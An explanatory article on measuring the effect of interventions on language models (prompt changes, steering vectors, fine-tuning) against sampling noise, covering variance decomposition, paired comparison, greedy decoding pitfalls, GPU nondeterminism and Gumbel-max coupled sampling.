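# Separating the effect of an intervention on a language model from sampling noise

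## The effect to be measured and the noise around it

A large language model writes one small piece of text at a time, drawing each piece at random using probabilities it computes from all the text before it. Two answers from the same model to the same question will therefore usually differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in whether they are right. When a researcher changes something, such as a sentence in the prompt or the weights of the network, this randomness makes it harder to tell what the change did, because some difference between "before" and "after" would have appeared without it.

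Researchers can separate the effect of an intervention from sampling noise by averaging many sampled answers, using the same random numbers with and without the intervention, or comparing the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling. These methods need different amounts of computation. They also differ in what they measure, which is easier to overlook. A method that removes the noise may measure a different effect from the one the researcher set out to find.

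### How a model produces a response

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A sampler picks one word at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

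Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" to 0.02. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises "all" to 0.95, while a temperature of 100 gives each of the four words a probability of 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

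A long response is a chain of such draws. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Even a little randomness per token adds up. Suppose two runs of one model had a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, given that they had agreed so far. They would stay identical over 200 tokens only about 13% of the time. Once they differ, they draw later tokens from different probabilities, because each token becomes input to every later step. A solution to a maths problem that opens with "Let x be" may therefore reach a different answer from one that opens with "First, count". A complete response sampled in this way is called a rollout.

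### What people change

An intervention is any deliberate change whose effect someone wants to measure, and the baseline is the same model and prompt without that change. The simplest intervention is a change to the prompt. For example, a developer might add "Answer concisely" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

Other interventions alter the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A researcher can add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers chosen to change the output in some way, such as making it more polite. A researcher can also patch an activation by copying it from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

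Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, with the base model from which training started. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), another fine-tuning study, reports behaviour rates from 100 responses per training condition, ten for each of ten inputs. A second model labelled whether each response showed the behaviour.

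Finally, an experimenter can change the text the model has produced so far, for instance by replacing one sentence halfway through a response and letting the model continue from there.

### Three effects under one name

Suppose someone reports that an intervention "made the model more accurate". The usual meaning is a difference in expected score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, perhaps 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Write p₀(y | x) for the probability of that response under the baseline and p₁(y | x) for its probability under the intervention. The expected score on one prompt is the average over all the responses the model could give, each weighted by its probability:

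S₀(x) = Σ p₀(y | x) · r(x, y)  and  S₁(x) = Σ p₁(y | x) · r(x, y)

where each sum runs over all responses y. The effect is the average of S₁(x) − S₀(x) over prompts. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, describe the difference in expected score as the standard way to compare two models on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues define the gain of a checkpoint over its base in the same way, holding the prompts and the scorer fixed. They also count the decoding settings and the stopping rule as part of what defines a model. That matters more than it may seem to: p₀ at temperature 0.5 is not p₀ at temperature 1, so the effect of one and the same intervention can differ between the two.

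This difference in expected score is an estimand, the exact quantity someone is trying to estimate. People often estimate one of two other quantities and describe the result as if it were this difference.

One measurable effect is the change in the probability of a given text. The experimenter supplies a continuation y* and computes log p₁(y* | x) − log p₀(y* | x), which involves no random draw. But a model can usually give a right answer in many wordings. Suppose a baseline writes "The answer is 12" in 60% of its rollouts, a bare "12" in 20%, and something wrong in the other 20%. If an intervention swaps the first two figures, the expected score stays at 80%, but the probability of "The answer is 12" falls to a third of what it was. Someone who measured only that sentence's probability would find a large and real effect on wording, even though the expected score had not changed.

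The other is the change in the single most likely answer, which researchers usually approximate with greedy decoding. It is an approximation because picking the most likely token at each step need not produce the most probable answer overall, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes. In the four-word example, suppose "the" scores 1 and any other word scores 0. An intervention that raises the logit of "the" from 0.9 to 1.1 lifts the expected score from 0.33 to 0.37, but the top word is still "all", so the greedy score stays at 0. Raising the logit to 1.3 instead lifts the expected score to 0.42 and the greedy score from 0 to 1. If the expected score is what matters, the greedy score misses the smaller change and greatly overstates the larger one.

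Measurements on real models show a similar gap. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines expected score under sampling and greedy accuracy as separate quantities, and *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports both. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, greedy decoding solved 57.1%, against 52.35% for sampling at temperature 0.8. In *Don't Ask* (2026), which studies ratings from 0 to 9 that models give on request, the greedy digit clustered on a few values. Its entropy, a measure of spread, ran from 0.53 to 1.06 bits across concepts. The expected digit, the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities, ran from 0.85 to 1.54. An intervention that shifted a rating by half a point could easily leave the greedy digit unchanged.

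### Two identical copies

In a thought experiment by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, an evaluator compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies, so there is no real effect to find. To add numbers to the example, suppose each copy answers the same 100 questions once, with a 50% chance of getting each one right.

Each answer, scored 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A hundred independent answers have a total variance of 25, so the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the same figure for a test of this size. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, so the difference between the copies has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7 points.

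The true effect is zero, but the copies would tie in only about 6% of repetitions, and a gap of ten points or more would appear in about 18%. If someone had added "Think carefully" to one copy's prompt and the phrase had done nothing, a gap that large could still have been mistaken for an effect of the phrase.

The gap between the two copies' scores depends on how the 50% accuracy arises. In this example, each copy has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. If both copies instead always got the same 50 questions right and always failed the other 50, each would score exactly 50 on every run and there would be no gap. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but they differ in how much of the uncertainty comes from the model's random draws and how much from which questions were included in the test.

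### Where the noise comes from

Random token choice is only one of the things that can move a score.

- Token sampling makes the score of one model on one prompt vary from run to run. This is sampling variance, which Wang calls prediction noise.
- The choice of questions matters because another 100, equally good, would have given another score. This is question variance, or data noise in Wang's terms. Whether it counts depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the wider claim carries more uncertainty.
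- Prompt wording can shift results even when the meaning stays the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, but cites earlier work in which formatting alone produced a spread of 76 points.
- A model acting as judge adds noise of its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error of a single mark at 1.2 points either way on a 10-point scale, and finds that about one outcome in four depends on which judge model the evaluator picks.
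- Hardware introduces numerical differences, because computers round when they add and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, its accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the setups; with 32-bit arithmetic the variation disappeared.

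Some judge bias cancels when the same judge scores the intervention and the baseline on the same questions. For example, if the judge marks every answer one point too high, subtracting the baseline score from the intervention score removes the extra point. But if the judge favours long answers and the intervention makes answers longer, that bias becomes part of the measured effect, and drawing more rollouts will not reveal it.

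Messing shows that adding questions does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of wording and judge. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the ordinary error estimates were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Those figures are for single scores, so they don't carry over directly to a difference between two conditions scored by the same judge, but they suggest how much uncertainty an error bar can leave out.

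### Bias, variance and the standard error

An estimator is a procedure that turns data into an estimate. For example, drawing one answer per question under each condition and subtracting the average scores is an estimator of the difference in expected score. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, the estimates would scatter around their own average. The estimator's variance measures how widely they scatter, and its bias is the difference between that average and the estimand. The average squared error of an estimate is the bias squared plus the variance. More data of the same kind normally reduces the variance but may not reduce the bias.

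For the identical copies, simple subtraction is unbiased but has high variance. Its estimates average to zero, the true effect.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. For the average of n independent scores, it equals the standard deviation of one score divided by √n, which for one copy is 0.5/√100, or 5 points. For the difference between the copies, it is about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, or about 14 points each way for the difference. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, cutting it from 7 points to 1 for the difference would take 5,000 questions instead of 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every reported score.

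Lowering the temperature reduces sampling noise, but it can bias the estimate if the estimand is the expected score at the original temperature. Suppose "all" is the right answer in the four-word case. At temperature 1, the expected score is 0.44, and averages over repeated samples vary around it. Greedy decoding returns "all" every time, so it always scores 1.00. As an estimate of the expected score at temperature 1, that result has zero variance and a bias of 0.56. As an estimate of the greedy score, it is unbiased.

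Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at the lower temperature. Wang concludes that, among the common ways to reduce sampling variance, only averaging and fixing the random seed leave the expected score unchanged. In a comparison, the bias cancels if it is the same on both sides, but this isn't guaranteed. When the logit of "the" went from 0.9 to 1.3 in the earlier example, the expected score rose by 0.09 and the greedy score by 1.

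## Repeated sampling and paired comparison

The most direct way to estimate a difference in expected score is to ask the model each question several times under both conditions. For each of N questions, the experimenter samples K rollouts from the baseline and K with the intervention, scores them all, and subtracts the baseline's average score from the intervention's. The mean of these N differences is an unbiased estimate, as is the difference between single answers.

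The method doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works on models available only through a company's API. It also scores only text that the model itself generated. It requires 2NK rollouts, and most of the planning goes into choosing N and K.

### Splitting the variance

Pick a question x at random, draw one rollout under each condition, and write D for the difference between their scores. The law of total variance splits the variance of D into two parts:

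Var(D) = Var(E[D | x]) + E[Var(D | x)]

The first part is the question variance of the difference, V_q. E[D | x] is the true effect on question x, S₁(x) − S₀(x), so V_q measures how much the effect varies between questions. An intervention that raised the chance of a right answer by 3 percentage points on every question would have a V_q of zero, but one that helped with algebra and hurt with geometry could have a large V_q even if its average effect were zero. The second part is the sampling variance, V_s, which measures how much D varies between draws on the same question. Because the two rollouts are independent, V_s is the sum of the sampling variances of the two conditions.

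Averaging K rollouts per condition divides V_s by K but leaves V_q alone. Averaging over N independently chosen questions divides both by N. Therefore:

Var(estimate) = V_q/N + V_s/(NK)

Statisticians have long used this split, and Miller applied it to language models in 2024.

For example, a test might have 500 questions, a V_q of 0.01 and a V_s of 0.36. This V_q means that the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across questions. This V_s is roughly what we would get if the model had a 76% chance of answering each question correctly under both conditions.

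| Rollouts per question and condition (K) | Rollouts in total | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 36,000 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.52 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.45 |

Going from 1 rollout to 36 makes the estimate more than four times as precise. At 36 rollouts, half of the variance comes from the choice of questions, so more rollouts cannot bring the standard error below 0.45.

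The standard error for a finished experiment is the standard deviation of the N per-question differences, divided by √N. This already includes both variances, so V_q and V_s don't need to be known separately. Treating all NK differences as independent observations would be a mistake. In this example, it would give a standard error of 0.27 points at K = 100, well under the floor. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, avoids this mistake by treating repeated answers to one question as a cluster.

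### Asking both conditions the same questions

The formula assumes that both conditions face the same questions. Written out, the question variance of the difference is:

V_q = Var(S₁) + Var(S₀) − 2 Cov(S₁, S₀)

If each condition had its own set of questions, the covariance would be zero and V_q would be the sum of the first two terms. The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard under both conditions, which is nearly always the case for an intervention on a single model. For two identical copies of a model, the covariance equals the variance, so V_q is zero however much the questions differ in difficulty. The only extra work in pairing is keeping the score for each question. Pairing doesn't reduce V_s, because independent draws on the same question have no covariance. Sharing random numbers between the conditions is meant to introduce some.

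Pairing answers by question can make a small difference easier to detect. Suppose each of 500 questions gets one right-or-wrong answer per condition. The two conditions agree on 460 questions, the intervention alone is right on 26, and the baseline alone is right on 14. The intervention leads by 12 questions, or 2.4 points. If both conditions are near 50% accuracy, an unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 3.2 points, which is larger than the lead. A paired analysis called McNemar's test uses only the 40 questions on which the conditions disagree. If either condition were equally likely to be the one that was right on each of these, the lead would have a standard deviation of √40, which is 6.3 questions or 1.3 points. The observed lead is 1.9 times that, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

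Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied paired comparison to 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. For the median pair, an unpaired test would have needed 2.15 times as many questions. The saving should be larger for most interventions, because a model usually resembles a slightly altered version of itself more closely than it resembles a different model.

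### More questions or more samples

When the total number of rollouts, NK, is fixed, the sampling part of the variance is fixed too, but the question part shrinks as N grows. If new questions took no effort to obtain, asking a new one would therefore always be at least as good as repeating an old one. In the example, 18,000 rollouts per condition would give a standard error of 0.45 points if each used a different question, compared with 0.63 points for 500 questions asked 36 times each.

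But the supply of questions is limited, and good ones are expensive to write. If preparing one more question costs as much as c pairs of rollouts, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to set K near √(c · V_s/V_q). With the figures above, that gives K = 6 when a question costs the same as one pair of rollouts, and K = 60 when it costs as much as a hundred pairs. If V_q is larger than V_s, repeats achieve little. In Miller's example of a single model whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds.

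The experimenter also has to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. Call it δ. To find an effect of that size 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, Miller's sample-size formula requires:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (V_q + V_s/K) / δ²

In other words, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The 500-question test can reliably detect an effect of 7.6 points at K = 1 and of 1.8 points at K = 36. Miller's example uses two models with no sampling noise, whose expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The variance should be 1/12, because each model contributes 1/12 and the covariance term removes 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

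A difference can be statistically significant even when the test was too small to detect it reliably. Kotawala describes two models that score 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The standard paired test gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional 0.05, but 10,042 is only about half the number of questions that the formula requires. If the true gap were 0.46 points, about half of such tests would not find a significant difference.

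Planning this way requires estimates of V_q and V_s from a pilot with at least two rollouts per question. With few rollouts, the variance of the per-question differences overestimates V_q because it includes leftover sampling noise. At K = 5 in the example, it would average 0.01 + 0.36/5 = 0.082, about eight times the true V_q. Adding questions would not correct this, but subtracting an estimate of V_s/K does. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimated question variance had a typical error of about 70%, even when resampling expanded the set to 2,000 questions.

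### How large the two parts are in practice

Miller gave formulas but little data on how much averaging helps. Wang's paper (December 2025, since revised) provides that data. For every pair of models on a benchmark, Wang computed the variance of the paired difference and, where several answers per question were available, split it into its question and sampling parts. Wang calls this all-pairs comparison and applied it to more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks.

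With one answer per question, the total variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy p is usually close to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single model's score. The standard error of a difference is therefore about the same as that of one score, or 2.2 points at 50% accuracy on 500 questions. Wang derives this by assuming that most questions are answered either correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time, and that both models have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

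Wang also found that the paired sampling variance usually exceeds the paired question variance at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half of that due to sampling. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling variance dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question variance dominated at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. As Miller had warned might happen, lowering the temperature had replaced noise that averaging over repeated samples can remove with question noise, which remains however many samples are taken.

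HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what pairing and averaging achieve together. These are Wang's approximate figures for typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
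| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Neither technique does much alone. Without pairing, the differences in difficulty between questions remain, and without averaging, the sampling noise remains.

The gain was larger still for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Wang compared their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require fixing a reported fault in real software. One run scored higher throughout training, but the difference was not detectable in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis with one prediction per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, lowering the p-value from about 0.09 to about 0.0005. The standard error due to questions was about a sixth of that due to sampling, the same ratio as in the 500-question example above. Averaging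 changed the estimand slightly, because the checkpoints are different models and the result describes a stretch of training instead of one checkpoint.

Most interventions are closer to this case than to a comparison of unrelated models, so Wang's results favour repeated sampling for them. However, Wang's data cover only right and wrong answers, and the proportions could differ for ratings of tone or rates of refusal.

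### When the average is the wrong target

Averaging estimates the expected score precisely, but Wang warns that the expected score is sometimes the wrong thing to care about. Suppose a baseline answers every question correctly 60% of the time and an intervention raises that to 90%. Someone who samples many answers and keeps the most common one would score 100% either way, so they would gain nothing from the intervention.

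The ranking of two models can even reverse when each gets many attempts per question. Suppose the baseline has a 10% chance on every question, while the altered model is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest. The expected score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 50%. But if a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer, as with a formal proof, the baseline will solve every question given enough attempts, while the altered model will still solve only half. Wang notes that fine-tuning can trade variety for reliability in this way.

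These quantities differ widely for coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a programming task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one agent repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5%. An intervention could raise the share of tasks solved in all five attempts and lower the share solved at least once without changing the single-attempt average.

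Averaging over many samples can also make a trivial effect highly significant. If a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time in one condition and 61% in the other, enough samples will show that the difference is almost certainly real. The experimenter needs some other standard to judge whether one percentage point matters.

### Related questions, fixed questions and single checkpoints

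Dividing by N assumes that the questions are independent draws from some wider population. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. The remedy is to add up the deviations from the mean difference within each group, and to treat the groups as the independent units:

SE = (1/N) · √( Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (Dᵢ − D̄))² )

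where Dᵢ is the average difference on question i and D̄ is the overall mean. For scores of single models, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats maths problems across languages. Kotawala looked at the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Four were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and grouping the questions by subject raised that to six. Wang's figures don't include this correction, so some of them are probably too optimistic.

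The same reasoning applies to rewordings of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their rewordings, to compute uncertainty. For experiments with more than two conditions, such as several strengths of one steering vector, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis and shows that the extended analysis matches Miller's formula when there are only two conditions.

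The question variance, V_q, should be left out when the only questions of interest are the ones tested. If a researcher wants to know whether a steering vector changes the answer to one particular prompt, there is no wider population of questions, and the variance is V_s/K. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, so only performance on those questions matters. In the 500-question example, dropping V_q would lower the standard error at K = 36 from 0.63 to 0.45, and more rollouts could bring it arbitrarily close to zero, but the claim would then cover only those 500 questions. Wang criticises papers that draw conclusions about a general ability from intervals that include only run-to-run variation.

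The effect of fine-tuning also varies with the random seed used in training. Rollouts from one checkpoint measure the effect of that checkpoint only, and another seed would have produced a different one. Wang compared pairs of training runs that differed only in their seed. The share of pairs with "significant" differences was higher than chance would produce on one benchmark and lower on another. Sampling more answers from one model doesn't reduce the variance between seeds, so a claim about a training method needs several models trained with different seeds.

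### Wording and judges

Messing analysed 141 responses to safety-test prompts, scored by three judge models, to measure how much variance prompt wording and the choice of judge add. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreement between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. Differences among the responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, interactions between judge and wording 12.4%, and repeating the same call less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges would nearly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Expanding to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by about another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

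On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, 80% of the variance came from the questions. A design that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used the same number of calls to cover more questions and wordings.

This is compatible with Wang's finding that repeats are very useful, because the two decompose different quantities. Messing decomposes the score itself, which includes the full effect of question difficulty and judge strictness. Wang decomposes the difference between paired scores, where the questions' shared difficulty and any constant strictness of the judge cancel. The judge and the wording then matter only to the extent that the intervention's effect depends on them. An experiment with a single judge can't estimate how much the effect depends on the judge.

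Evidence from finance suggests that it can be large. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on thirteen measures. On average, 34% of the variation came from differences between transcripts that were common to the models. Another 33% came from some models scoring higher than others overall, which subtraction would remove. The last 32% came from differences between models that varied from transcript to transcript. These percentages depended heavily on the measure, and the differences common to the models made up 74% of the variation for sentiment but only 13% for integrity.

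### Agents and other expensive runs

Repeated sampling takes the most compute where runs vary most. Bjarnason and colleagues collected agent runs that averaged about 430,000 tokens each. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, even though the software started from the same state each time.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models at two temperatures in two scaffolds (the programs that supply a model with tools and context). Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes 9 full runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These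 figures cover only sampling variance on the fixed tasks, so a claim about software repair in general must also account for V_q/N, the variance from the choice of tasks.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of agent and model made 52 runs each. The median standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 separating the six pairings' averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings scored higher 28 to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, about seven standard errors, yet the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time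 when each was run once.

The smaller model's runs in that last comparison took place a day earlier, through a hosted service that can change its software or routing without notice. Alternating runs between the two conditions protects against this kind of drift.

A few runs also give a poor estimate of the noise. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build web applications, reports standard deviations from three runs per model and calls them coarse. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation based on three runs extends from about half the observed value to six times it. *ORAgentBench* (2026), also with three runs, reports its standard deviations as descriptive statistics and doesn't build confidence intervals from them.

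Keeping the result of every task allows a much more precise estimate of the variance between runs. Wang simulated 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success, over five runs. Averaging the variances of the individual questions gave an estimate about 500 times less variable than one based on the five overall scores.

Results for each task also show where more runs would help. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Extra runs on those 16 would reduce the sampling variance most, as long as the intervention doesn't make the stable cases unstable.

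Some evaluations consist of a handful of attempts at one long task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's model completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint and said that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what frontier models can do.

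Fisher's exact test is suited to counts this small. It calculates the probability that randomly dividing the twenty attempts, nine of them successful, into two groups of ten would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. That probability is about 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would often produce such a gap. The test is conservative, but the less conservative mid-p version still gives about 0.22.

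The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side is unreliable here. For 3 out of 10 it runs from 2% to 58%, and for 0 out of 10 it would have no width. Wilson's interval contains every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. It gives 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. Newcombe's method combines these intervals and gives a range of −12 to +60 percentage points for the difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to detect the difference 80% of the time. AISI has other evidence of an improvement, since the newer checkpoint also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

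## Greedy decoding, fixed seeds and shared random numbers

Averaging removes sampling noise slowly, so many experimenters try to control the randomness directly. They often treat three different techniques as one. Greedy decoding removes the random draw. A fixed seed keeps the draw but makes it repeatable, because a computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Coupled sampling uses the same random numbers for the baseline and the intervention, so that chance affects both in the same way.

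Greedy decoding changes the estimand. A fixed seed by itself makes a run reproducible but no more accurate. Coupled sampling still estimates the difference in expected score and can reduce the variance several times over.

### What greedy decoding hides and exaggerates

Suppose a model either answers a request or refuses it, and its first token decides which. An intervention raises the probability of refusing from 10% to 45%. Under greedy decoding the model answers in both conditions, so the measured effect is zero however often the experimenter repeats the test.

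Greedy decoding can instead exaggerate an effect. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) delete single words from the text before a given position and check whether the most likely next word changes. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, while "significant" stayed at 12.1%. The greedy output switched from "complete" to "significant", although neither word's probability ever reached 15%.

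Over a whole test, the greedy effect is the change in the share of questions the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) measure an effect of this kind in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, where they use a steering vector to push a model either to answer from memory or to copy a false answer from its prompt. They decode greedily in all their steering experiments so that any change comes from the vector and not from sampling variance.

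That reasoning is sound for what they measure, which is how often the greedy answer exactly matches the true or the false one. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a strong push towards memory raised the share of true answers from near zero to 66% for Gemma2-2B and to 25% for the smaller OLMo-2-0425-1B. But we can't tell from the greedy answers what happened on the other 75% of OLMo's questions. The vector may have done nothing there, or it may have raised the true answer to just below first place. Greedy decoding also doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Farahani and colleagues used 300 questions per dataset to compare layers and strengths, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

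Sampling a few rollouts alongside the greedy response can reveal an effect that the greedy response doesn't show. In the refusal example, five rollouts would include at least one refusal 95% of the time with the intervention and 41% without it. Five rollouts on one prompt give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. If people will use the model with greedy decoding, though, the greedy score is the right estimand and this check is unnecessary.

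### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text every time. On a shared server it often doesn't, because the order in which numbers are added can vary, and rounding depends on that order. For example, the 16-bit BF16 format can't represent odd whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258.

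A model's logits come from long sums. The order of addition depends on how the software divides the work, which can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Other users' requests can therefore change the logits slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this change can reverse their ranking, and the generated texts then diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the GPU programs, called kernels, so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses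 were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26.

An experimenter who runs each condition once with greedy decoding cannot see this noise, and the usual error bar does not include it. It also affects methods that fix the random numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that reproducing their sampled texts requires the same kernels as well as the same random streams.

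### How coupled sampling works

If a baseline scores 50 with one seed and would have scored 57 with another, rerunning the first seed will return 50 every time, which hides the noise without removing it. Fixing the seed makes the estimated effect more accurate only when it causes chance to affect both conditions in the same way, so that the noise partly cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other.

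The usual way to link them is the Gumbel-max trick, which splits the choice of a token into a fixed part and a random part:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g = −ln(−ln u). These numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. Their average is about 0.58.
2. The program adds each token's g to its logit, after dividing the logit by the temperature.
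3. It picks the token with the largest sum.

This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. It uses fresh noise at each position, so a response depends on a table with one noise number for each combination of position and token. In coupled sampling, both conditions use the same table.

In the earlier four-word example, the logits were 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Suppose the noise numbers are 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.4. The sums are then 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.9, so the baseline produces "all". If an intervention raises only the logit of "the", to 1.0, its sum is 1.3 and the model still produces "all". If the intervention raises it to 1.3, the sum is 1.6 and the model produces "the". With the noise held fixed, the word changes only when the intervention gives another token the largest sum. The model therefore never switches to a token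 whose logit rose by less than the logit of the original choice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

Each condition still uses ordinary Gumbel noise, so every response is as likely as it would be with independent draws. Coupling changes only which responses are paired, so the expected difference in score stays the same.

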